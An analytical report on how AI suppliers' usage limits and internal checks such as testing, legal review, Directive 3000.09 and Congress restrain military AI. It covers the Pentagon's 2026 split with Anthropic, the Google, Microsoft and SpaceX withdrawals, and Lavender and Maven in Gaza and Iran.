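Within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Its stated limits look very similar to Anthropic's, with one more prohibition than Anthropic had insisted on. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes principles from July, in which OpenAI said its contracts allow no use for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or "high-stakes automated decisions".

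The Pentagon probably accepted these limits because of how OpenAI worded them. The extracts OpenAI published at the time let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. They barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control, so the limit would change if the policy did.

OpenAI also said that it would run the models in the cloud with its own safety filters, and that staff with security clearances would stay involved. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He was not neutral, having just lost the customer to OpenAI, but he had a point that the published wording added little to existing law. Still, a company that runs its own model has some chance of noticing and stopping misuse, which Anthropic did not have. OpenAI's contract could therefore restrain the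 Pentagon more in practice than Anthropic's did, despite its weaker wording. Outsiders can't tell whether it does, because they haven't seen the whole contract or how the filters work on classified systems.

The public reacted quickly. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that the number of Americans deleting the ChatGPT app almost quadrupled in a day, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. OpenAI's head of robotics resigned. Sam Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and within days OpenAI added explicit wording against domestic surveillance of Americans.

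This is one of the few cases in which bad publicity changed the terms of a military AI contract. The change protected Americans, many of whom are OpenAI's customers, but not the foreigners whom the same models might help to watch or attack. That fits the research on reputation, which found that companies lost little when they harmed outsiders.

Other companies asked for less than Anthropic did. Elon Musk's company xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work before Anthropic's deadline. In April, The Information reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly said that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gave Google no right to veto lawful military decisions, so Google could only hope the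 Pentagon would comply. In May the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks with several more companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia.

### Did Anthropic's refusal change what the military could do?

Anthropic's refusal mostly changed who supplied the military. By 10 September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work away from Anthropic, and it had moved the Maven work months earlier, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster. He had every reason to praise the replacements, but there is no public evidence that the military gave up an operation because of the refusal. The military also kept using Claude during the changeover, including in the war with Iran, so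 it never had to work without a model.

The refusal may have weakened the bargaining position of the next supplier that tries the same thing. Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on one model and that the Pentagon now wanted several. If a company objects in future, the Pentagon can move the work to another model already running on its systems.

The government treated one Anthropic product, Mythos, differently, even while it was fighting the company in court. When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April, few if any rivals could match it at finding flaws in software. White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on it that month, and Lin's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun to use it. So a supplier has more leverage when it sells something others don't, although nothing public suggests that Anthropic used Mythos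 to win back its two prohibitions.

Refusing could have cost Anthropic far more than its Pentagon contract, which was worth at most about $100m a year. Anthropic estimated that the government's full set of measures would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026 alone, because contractors and other agencies would leave too. On that estimate, it would lose at least twenty times the contract's annual value.

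Lin's rulings blocked the broadest measures. The dispute did not ruin Anthropic, which listed on the stock market on 19 November, valued at almost $2tn. A smaller company facing the same threat would probably have signed. The day after the listing, Michael said on television that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk. In remarks quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a much wider set of uses than the two prohibitions in the court record.

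### Google leaves Project Maven and comes back

Google had tried to limit its military work eight years earlier. In 2017 it began helping Project Maven, which at the time analysed drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter in 2018 asking the company to stay out of "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google told staff it would not renew its Maven contract when it expired the following March. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

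The pressure came from AI researchers, who were scarce and hard for Google to replace. A rival would have hired any of them within days. The contract was small, so Google gave up little by leaving it.

Maven continued after Google left, with Palantir and other companies taking over the work. Google's exit may have slowed the project, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much. The project wasn't run noticeably more carefully afterwards, and it lost a supplier whose staff had been willing to object.

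In February 2025 Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles, less than seven years after making it. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that democracies should lead in AI development and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on national security. By then Google was competing with OpenAI and others for government work, and it had become less tolerant of staff protests. Companies can keep a voluntary limit most easily when they lose little business by doing so, and by 2025 this one had become a commercial disadvantage.

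### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft withdrew some services that a military customer was already using. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with two Israeli publications, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had stored recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. The company opened an inquiry, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, said it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

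This case fits the research on reputation less well. Microsoft acted even though the people under surveillance were outsiders and the customer was the one watching them. Staff had protested for months against its work for the Israeli military, and some investors had also asked questions. So outsiders can sometimes get protection from a company if its employees campaign for them and journalists find the evidence.

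Microsoft relied on journalists to learn how the ministry was using its service. It ran the data centres but had promised customers not to look at their content, and Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not access. The company confirmed parts of the story from its own business records, such as how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands. A supplier that hosts a service can therefore cut it off quickly but cannot always tell when it should.

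Microsoft's withdrawal probably did little to stop the surveillance. The Guardian reported that the unit moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, and that its sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. An Israeli official said the decision did not harm the military's operational capabilities. Officials usually say this when they lose a supplier, but the claim is more credible here because the unit had apparently moved the data before Microsoft acted.

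### When withdrawal works

A supplier can seriously hamper a military by withholding a service if it runs that service itself and the military has no good substitute. Both conditions held in 2022, when Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend its Starlink satellite internet service to the area around Crimea for a drone attack on the Russian fleet. Musk, who controls the company, said he refused because he didn't want SpaceX to be complicit in a major escalation of the war. No other network could do the same job at short notice, so his decision constrained its military customer in a way that Google's had not.

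| Supplier | Could it stop the service at once? | Substitutes | Effect on the military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | No, it let the contract expire | Several companies | Others took over the work |
| SpaceX, Ukraine, 2022 | Yes | Almost none | No connection for the planned attack |
| Microsoft, Unit 8200, 2025 | Yes | Other large cloud companies | The unit reportedly moved its data |
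| Anthropic, the Pentagon, 2026 | No, it had no access to models in use | OpenAI, xAI and others, within months | The Pentagon changed supplier |

The effect of withdrawing a model also depends on how much notice the supplier gives. An army that needs four months to replace a model loses only the cost of switching if it gets six months' notice, but must manage without the model for four months if the supplier cuts it off overnight. Abrupt withdrawal therefore gives a supplier much more power, but it may also endanger people who depend on the system, and it is what the Pentagon said it feared from Anthropic.

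Governments can also prepare for a supplier's withdrawal. They can run models on their own computers, keep several suppliers and insist on "any lawful use" terms. They can also use models with published weights, which nobody can take back once the military has a copy. If these measures fail, the American government might turn to the Defense Production Act, although no court has decided whether the act could force a company to drop its usage limits or retrain a model.

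A supplier's limits would be much harder to avoid if every leading company insisted on them. In February, employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their companies to back Anthropic's two prohibitions. If the companies had done so, the Pentagon would have had to accept the limits, use weaker models or try to force a company to drop them. But much like the two companies in the earlier example that could each gain by releasing first, each could win Anthropic's share of the work by accepting the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI announced its agreement before the day was over.

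## What restrains militaries instead?

An army that nobody can sue, and that can replace any supplier that objects, may still have reasons to be careful with AI. A system that fails in battle can get the army's own soldiers killed. Lawyers, testers and senior officials may have to approve a new weapon before anyone uses it, and politicians may turn against a programme that embarrasses them. Most of the public evidence on these restraints is American. Since 2025 the Pentagon has weakened several of them, and Congress has tried to strengthen some.

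### The wish for weapons that work

The rule for delay implies that even an army that doesn't compensate others for harm will wait if enough of the harm would fall on itself. Former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz and others argue that this self-interest makes militaries cautious about AI. Commanders want predictable weapons and are reluctant to depend on one that might miss the enemy or hit their own side.

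Ukraine's experience supports this argument. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) reports that autonomous drones from American start-ups made many errors, were hard to repair and failed against fairly basic jamming. Ukraine has made only limited use of them, although it badly needed weapons.

Patriot, an American air-defence system, is the best-documented case of a military correcting an automated weapon. It tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can fire with very little human involvement. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. Two days later another battery locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot attacked the battery's radar. On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. The system had apparently mistaken both downed aircraft for missiles, according to Trench Art's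 *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. The Army Research Laboratory calculated that 18% of Patriot's engagements in the campaign were against friendly aircraft, which would be two in eleven.

The Army responded without a court forcing it to. After the third incident, commanders barred crews from using the fully automatic mode. The general in charge of the Army's air and missile defence centre asked for a study of how crews and machines had worked together. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* summarises the study's advice, which was to give operators effective control over the automation and to reconsider how much expertise a crew needs. The Pentagon also commissioned a review from the Defense Science Board, an independent advisory panel, whose task force worked from August 2003 to June 2004. The panel found that a battery couldn't count on getting data from other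 units and could be "very much alone", as MIT Technology Review reported. It recommended more human control and changes to the software, displays and training.

This was a serious response, but it came after three deaths, and Patriot stayed in service. SpaceNews reported that the board still called Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success". Withdrawing it would have left troops exposed to Iraqi missiles, so even an army that cared only about its own people had a reason to keep using a flawed system. *Patriot Wars*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, attributes the shootdowns to a mix of human and machine failures. Friendly fire has continued since. In December 2024 a US Navy ship mistook an American fighter over the Red Sea for a Houthi missile and shot it down, according to New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI*. Both crew members ejected.

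Self-interest does much less for foreign civilians. Suppose software estimates the probability p that a building is an enemy post. Let M be what the army loses by sparing a real post, and W what it loses by striking the wrong building. An army that considers only its own losses will strike if

p × M > (1 − p) × W

or, rearranged, if p is greater than W / (M + W). If the wrong building might hold its own soldiers, W could be nine times M, and the army would want to be more than 90% sure. If it could hold only a foreign family, and a mistaken strike cost the army a quarter of M in wasted missiles and bad publicity, the army would strike once it was more than 20% sure. The software could be equally accurate in both cases.

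The law of war rules out the second calculation because it requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify a target, but it doesn't specify how sure they must be. Self-interest also affects how an army spends its money. An army has more reason to track its own vehicles than to keep its list of foreign schools up to date, and officials blamed Minab partly on outdated intelligence.

In some wars, commanders have a military reason to protect foreign civilians. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who led the coalition in Afghanistan, restricted air strikes on houses because he believed civilian deaths were turning Afghans against his forces. That reason is weaker for a military that bombs a country from a distance and doesn't need its people's cooperation.

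Self-interest may also restrain militaries less as machines replace soldiers. A software failure in a crewed aircraft may kill the pilot, while a crash of a cheap drone may lose the army only the drone. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply such systems. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* describes it as part of a shift from costly conventional weapons to cheaper autonomous ones. Commanders would still dislike drones that missed their targets, but they could accept a much higher failure rate than in crewed aircraft.

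### Legal reviews and Directive 3000.09

In a weapons review, a state checks whether a new weapon can be used within the law of war before using it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires the states that have joined it to carry out these reviews and decide whether international law would forbid the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol, but Pentagon policy has required similar reviews since the 1970s.

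The reviewers, usually military lawyers, ask fairly narrow questions: whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target. A rifle passes, although a soldier can murder someone with it. A target-recognition system would probably pass too if it could tell tanks from buses in the conditions its makers specified. Commanders would then have to use it only in those conditions.

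No outside body enforces Article 36, and states don't have to publish their weapons reviews, so it is impossible to count how often a review has stopped an AI weapon. AI also raises problems that rifles don't, because software that only recommends targets may not count as a weapon, and a model that passed its review in March may behave differently after an update in April. In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want lawyers to be roadblocks. The duty to review weapons remained, but military lawyers now have more reason to fear giving an unwelcome answer.

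The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. It covers weapons that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human action. It does not forbid these weapons, and Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense reported.

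The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, explain that an officer could meet this requirement without manually controlling the weapon, by assessing an area, deciding to send the weapon in, and letting it choose its targets there. Normally, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before anyone uses it in operations. The deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews for an urgent military need.

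The directive is also meant to prevent "unintended engagements". The Federation of American Scientists noted that in the 2012 version these include unacceptable levels of harm to civilians as well as attacks on the wrong target. So on paper, the directive protects some people whom military self-interest does not. But whether harm is unacceptable depends on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent, so harm that a commander lawfully accepted in advance does not count as a failure. The army in Sullivan's example, which finds ten times as many targets, could kill ten times as many civilians and still comply fully with the directive.

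Some important systems need no senior review. The directive exempts certain defensive weapons that people supervise, so a Patriot battery protecting a base would probably not need this review. Software such as Maven also falls largely outside the rule if a person chooses each target from its suggestions. *Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that links the steps from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right.

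In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), the order also calls for reliable, controllable AI and makes commanders at every level personally accountable for some of its requirements. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September, but the Pentagon had apparently not published a new version by late November. A revision could close the gap around targeting software or loosen the approvals, so it is too early to say whether the order has weakened this check.

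### The testing office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after rifles jammed in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun called Sergeant York did badly in tests. The office oversees tests in which ordinary soldiers use a weapon in realistic conditions, and it reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary. Such tests have led the Pentagon to cancel weapons, including Sergeant York, which it dropped in 1985 after further trials, although it had already spent about $1.8bn on the gun.

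In a more recent case, the Army gave Microsoft a contract of about $480m in 2018 for prototypes of augmented-reality headsets, which show soldiers information on top of what they see. A production contract worth up to about $22bn followed in March 2021. In tests, soldiers complained of headaches and nausea, and in the 2023 budget Congress refused most of the money the Army had requested to buy more. Toh and Ayoub report that the Army has since passed the contract to another company, Anduril. Testers caught the danger before the Army bought the headsets in large numbers, but as with Sergeant York, the problem affected the weapon's users. The office judges whether weapons are effective, suitable, survivable and lethal. It doesn't judge harm to civilians separately, though a system that often misidentified its targets should fail the test of effectiveness.

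The office is much smaller than it was. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to drop work that the law did not require. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports a cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, a loss of about three quarters. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has a table whose rows add up to 89 posts before the cut, 30 afterwards and 45 by January 2026. By that count, the office lost about two thirds of its civilian posts and has since regained 15.

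The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, or programmes they lacked the expertise to judge. For about two months they also had trouble accessing test data, because the order ended the contract with the institute that held the data.

Hegseth reorganized the Pentagon's testing office because, according to his memo, "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" were slowing the delivery of good weapons (NavyCRF, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*). He also expected to save $300m a year. The armed services have their own testers, so the office did repeat some of their work, and GAO accepted that the changes had streamlined some processes.

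Critics reply that a service has an interest in its own weapons passing their tests. William LaPlante, a former head of Pentagon weapons buying, said the office was needed "to keep people honest", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. GAO found a higher risk that weapons will reach troops with unrecorded faults. Its finding was about the office's capacity, and it did not identify a weapon that had failed because of the cuts, though such a failure could take years to appear.

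The cuts may matter more for AI than for ships or tanks, since AI projects often enter service by faster routes. Only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the Pentagon's main fast route were on the office's oversight list in February 2026. GAO was also concerned that the services might be choosing fast routes to avoid testing, according to a letter to Hegseth that Senator Warren's office (2026) published in August. The letter adds that by the end of July the Pentagon had removed from its website all the office's unclassified annual reports, which were one of the few ways for outsiders to learn that a weapon did not work.

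Another GAO report, from October 2026, offers a rare look at AI projects specifically. GAO surveyed officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI weapons and tools, and asked whether they followed six 2021 principles for responsible AI. Most had at least begun to do so. But four said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

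Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The staffing figures are more worrying. In 2023 the division that teaches these principles across the Pentagon got permission to hire ten people, but in February 2026 only three posts were filled. GAO thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. The principles are also set out only in a memo, so a project that ignores them breaks no binding rule.

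### Commanders and civilian-harm staff

Commanders answer for how their units use weapons. Directive 3000.09 requires them to use autonomous weapons with appropriate care and within the law of war (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). Criminal liability for an honest mistake is unlikely, but a reprimand can end a career. In 2015, the crew of an American gunship mistook a hospital in Kunduz for a Taliban-held building and destroyed it, killing 42 people. The military disciplined 16 service members, including a general, but none faced criminal charges.

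The threat of discipline falls mainly on the people closest to a strike. If an officer in Kunduz had relied on software with a good record, investigators might have blamed the software, and the people who approved it might have moved to other jobs years earlier. Discipline therefore gives officers a reason to check a system's output, but does much less to delay its purchase. It also depends on the military choosing to punish someone, which it did not do after the 2021 Kabul drone strike.

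The Kabul strike did lead to a wider reform, largely because of the press. The Pentagon first defended the strike, but New York Times reporters then showed that the man targeted was an aid worker. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm. It put specialists in military headquarters and set up a centre to study past errors, and Congress then wrote the centre into law. These staff could make checks that self-interest does not lead militaries to make, such as whether a building on a target list had become a school.

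Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon has since sharply curtailed its work on assessing the risk of civilian harm. The cuts fit Hegseth's view that restrictive rules put American troops in danger, and in September 2025 he promised "maximum lethality, not tepid legality". Extra checks can let an enemy escape or leave soldiers under fire for longer, but that argument is much weaker for targets such as buildings, which planners choose days or months in advance. Of all the restraints that have weakened since 2025, foreign civilians probably needed these assessments most, because little else protects them.

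### Voters, allies and the press

Public anger can restrain a military quickly when its own soldiers die. In October 1993, 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu, and within days President Clinton announced that the United States would leave Somalia. Hundreds of Somalis probably died in the battle too, but their deaths influenced his decision much less. Voters, like a company's customers, seem to react most strongly to harm to people they identify with. Autonomous weapons also weaken this restraint, because fewer of a country's own soldiers die in a war fought with drones.

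Allies can demand answers that a foreign family can't. Britain held its own inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. Allies can also refuse bases or intelligence, and most of America's European allies have joined Additional Protocol I, so they may hesitate to help with strikes they think are unlawful. In November 2025 Britain reportedly stopped sharing some intelligence about suspected drug boats because it thought the American strikes on them were unlawful, but the strikes continued. A large military can usually do without one ally's help, but a small one that depends on American weapons can't ignore the United States as easily.

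Of these outsiders, reporters have helped foreign victims the most, but they need a source or a site they can visit. They could find the aid worker's family in Kabul, but they would have much more trouble learning that a model had a high error rate at night unless someone with a security clearance told them.

### Slow buying and the January strategy

Some delays are unrelated to anyone's judgement of the risk. Before software can run on a military network, an official must grant an authorisation to operate, which mainly certifies that its security is good enough. Suppose a unit wants one program that summarises repair manuals and another that picks out vehicles to attack. Both may wait months for this approval, but the process won't show whether the second program confuses buses with missile launchers.

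Buying large weapons takes years. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines* (2026) reports that the average time to deliver a new capability rose again this year, despite repeated promises to go faster. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), some programmes entered a fast route with technology that wasn't ready, which slowed them down. Delay can give people time to notice a flaw, but it can also hold up the repair, so an army may keep using software it knows is faulty.

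In his AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth set out to remove these delays. The memo, published by the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, lists security approvals, testing, certification, contracting and hiring among the "blockers" to eliminate. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in statute. The Pentagon's AI office must get the latest commercial models to the forces within 30 days of public release.

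Hegseth wrote in a memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means how far a system does what people intend. The memo doesn't define the term, so he may have meant a model that tries to deceive its users, or just one that is less dependable than he would like.

The memo argues for speed on the grounds that military AI is a race, that troops can't rely on models that are months or years old, and that putting new tools in soldiers' hands will reveal faults within days. The last argument is a serious one, because a fault that soldiers report on Monday and engineers fix by Friday may do less harm than one left until a yearly test. But this works best when users can see the error, as a clerk can when a summary is bad. An officer who orders a strike on the wrong house may never learn of the mistake.

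His claim about risk can't be equally true of every system. It is plausible for an office chatbot, where an error usually does little harm, and for a drone interceptor that troops under attack need at once. It is much harder to defend for software that selects targets in a war that the United States chose to start. Yet the memo sets the same expectations for seven projects that range from office work to what it calls "kill chain execution". It requires monthly reports on speed and measures of how much people use each system. None of its measures explicitly covers errors or harm to civilians, though some could come under "mission impact".

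The limit on the board's power is important, because many of the checks on military AI exist only in Pentagon policy:

| Check | What it rests on | Who enforces it | Change since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational testing of major weapons | Statute | The testing office | Lost most of its civilian posts, then regained some |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | A Pentagon directive | Senior officials | Trump ordered a rewrite; Congress must hear of waivers |
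| Legal review of new weapons | Pentagon policy | Military lawyers | Hegseth dismissed two of the most senior lawyers |
| Responsible AI principles | A memo | Nobody, in practice | Three of ten posts filled |
| Work to reduce civilian harm | Partly statute | Specialist staff | Sharp cuts |
| Security approval | Statute and policy | Security officials | Orders to approve faster |

The memo doesn't say whether the board could set aside Directive 3000.09, which has its own waiver procedure. A statute doesn't guarantee much either, since the testing office lost most of its civilian staff even though the law requires the office to exist.

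Since September 2026, the Pentagon has also required a person to review and approve any change that AI makes to safety-critical code, and required teams to record which models they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. These rules should catch some programming errors, but they don't address whether a targeting model is accurate enough to use.

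### What Congress has done

Congress controls how the military uses AI mainly through the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. The act for 2026 contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI, many of them meant to speed up its use. It also requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days if it waives Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and to explain why in an unclassified notice. The Pentagon can still waive the directive, but officials who do so know that Congress will be told.

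The act also requires a standard method for assessing AI models. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the method isn't due until June 2027, and that the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. If the Pentagon meets its own 30-day target, it will have replaced many of its models several times by then. A system counts as major if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so a targeting tool with 40 users might not qualify, even though a chatbot for payroll clerks would.

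On testing, the act tells the defence secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. But the Pentagon's next budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by two thirds, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Congress had also asked for a report on how the reorganisation had affected testing. The office missed the deadline and still had not sent the report by May, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

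The Senate's draft for 2027 goes further. In June, its armed services committee, which had a Republican majority, accepted much of a Democratic bill on autonomous weapons. The draft would write the existing reviews into law, so that no future secretary could remove them with a memo. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have to record how it chose its targets. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. AI could not make the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

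The requirement to keep records could help the victims of a mistaken strike. The records would presumably stay secret, but an investigator or a congressional committee could at least find out what the software had recommended. The draft's weakness is that it relies on the testing office, which the Pentagon wants to cut, to make sure these systems work as expected.

The House version requires less, directing the Pentagon to update its own policy on autonomous systems and mostly leaving the details to officials. The House Armed Services Committee also included a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying new models rapidly.

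Negotiators were still working on a joint text of the bill in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. The Democrats won both chambers in that month's elections and take control in January. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that they have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, but describes the bill's prospects as uncertain, largely because the parties disagree about spending levels and the war with Iran.

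## Have militaries deployed AI earlier or with less care than companies?

The Pentagon gave its staff a general-purpose chatbot three years after ChatGPT became public, later than many companies did. It has moved much faster with targeting software, and Ukraine has moved faster still with drones. It is harder to tell whether either has taken less care than companies, because most test results and error rates are secret.

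### Office chatbots

The US armed services began by restricting generative AI. On 29 September 2023 the Space Force barred staff from putting government data into it without official approval, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Pumps the Brakes on ChatGPT-Like Technology With Temporary Ban*. The memo cited "data aggregation risks", according to Reuters' *US Space Force pauses use of AI tools like ChatGPT* (2023). Axios' *AI hits trust hurdles with U.S. military* reports that the Navy's chief information officer also advised against using commercial models in operations, citing their security weaknesses.

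Companies did much the same. JPMorgan Chase restricted ChatGPT in February 2023, and Samsung banned such tools that May after engineers pasted confidential source code into one. All of these organisations feared leaking their own secrets. A leak harms the organisation itself, so an army has as much reason as a bank to prevent one, whether or not anyone can sue.

JPMorgan lifted its limits sooner, introducing its own platform for language models in summer 2024. Within eight months, about 200,000 of its roughly 317,000 staff had access. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025, nearly a year and a half after the bank's platform. Some units had used smaller military chatbots before then, including NIPRGPT, which the Air Force introduced as an experiment in June 2024.

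GenAI.mil passed a million users in its first two months, according to the War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. DefenseScoop (2026) reported 1.5 million in June, and Fortune (2026) reported 1.7 million at the start of September, out of a workforce of 3 million. Later that month, Graham (2026) reported more than 2 million users in one week. The Pentagon therefore took about nine months to reach two thirds of its staff, much like JPMorgan. These are the department's own figures, and someone who asked a single question may count as a user.

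Hegseth told the whole workforce to start using the platform at once and make it part of their daily work, Lopez reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. Chief executives give similar orders to their own firms, contrary to Sullivan's argument that such pressure from the top has no equivalent in the private sector, where each firm decides for itself. In April 2025 the head of the software company Shopify told staff that he expected all of them to use AI, and that teams asking for more people would first have to show why AI couldn't do the work.

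Some users of GenAI.mil have worried about invented answers and leaks of sensitive data, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. Bank staff have the same worries, and no public test compares the two sectors' error rates. The military adopted AI for office work later than large companies did, and there is no good evidence that it did so less carefully.

### Israel's target lists

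The most quoted figure about AI targeting comes from Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli armed forces until January 2023. In an interview that year, he said the army used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new system had produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021. Sullivan attributes this increase to two systems, Gospel, which recommends buildings and other sites, and Lavender, which rates how likely a person is to belong to an armed group. The army has confirmed that it uses Gospel.

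Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from anonymous sources. In April 2024 the magazine +972 published a report by Yuval Abraham in which six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90% were correct, and the army then approved wide use of the lists. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. Two of the officers said the army accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant.

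If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Nobody outside the army knows how many of them the army attacked.

The army denied much of this, saying that it uses no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because officers in a hurry can spend 20 seconds on a target even when the rules require an independent examination. The dispute is therefore partly about whether officers followed the rules, and records of what the software recommended and why would help to settle it. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, notes that public reporting doesn't even establish what data Gospel uses.

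If the officers were telling the truth, the army tested Lavender and then accepted a high error rate in identifying people it might kill. That is strong evidence that it took less care than a civilian regulator would demand. But the political scientist Jon Lindsay, a former US Navy intelligence officer, argues in an article republished by Georgia Tech (2026) that loose rules of engagement probably explain more of the excessive civilian deaths in Gaza than officers' trust in machines. For example, commanders chose the limit of 15 or 20 civilians, and a perfectly accurate Lavender would not have changed that limit.

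### Maven and Claude in the war with Iran

Maven's first task was to find objects in drone video. According to Kreps, Maven went from training algorithms to live operations in less than a year. Google began working on driverless cars in 2009, and its successor company Waymo opened a fully driverless taxi service to the general public only in October 2020. But a driverless car acts on its mistakes immediately, while the early Maven marked objects for analysts, who could catch its mistakes by looking at the same video.

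A few of Maven's accuracy rates have become public. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, while Maven was right about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. The corps valued Maven mostly for its speed. The software has changed a lot since then, and no comparable figures exist for the version used against Iran.

Steckler reports that the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of that war, or about 340 a day. According to an official he cites at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, computer vision raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000. If the official is right, the software let the military process targets much faster than it attacked them. Commanders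 could have used the spare capacity to check each target for longer, but nothing public shows whether they did.

Claude's role in the attack is uncertain. The Wall Street Journal first reported its use, citing unnamed sources, and Angelo (2026) repeated the report in *Trump’s strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars*. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, said on the record only that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The Pentagon later spoke about replacing Claude in Maven, which leaves little doubt that Claude was part of that system.

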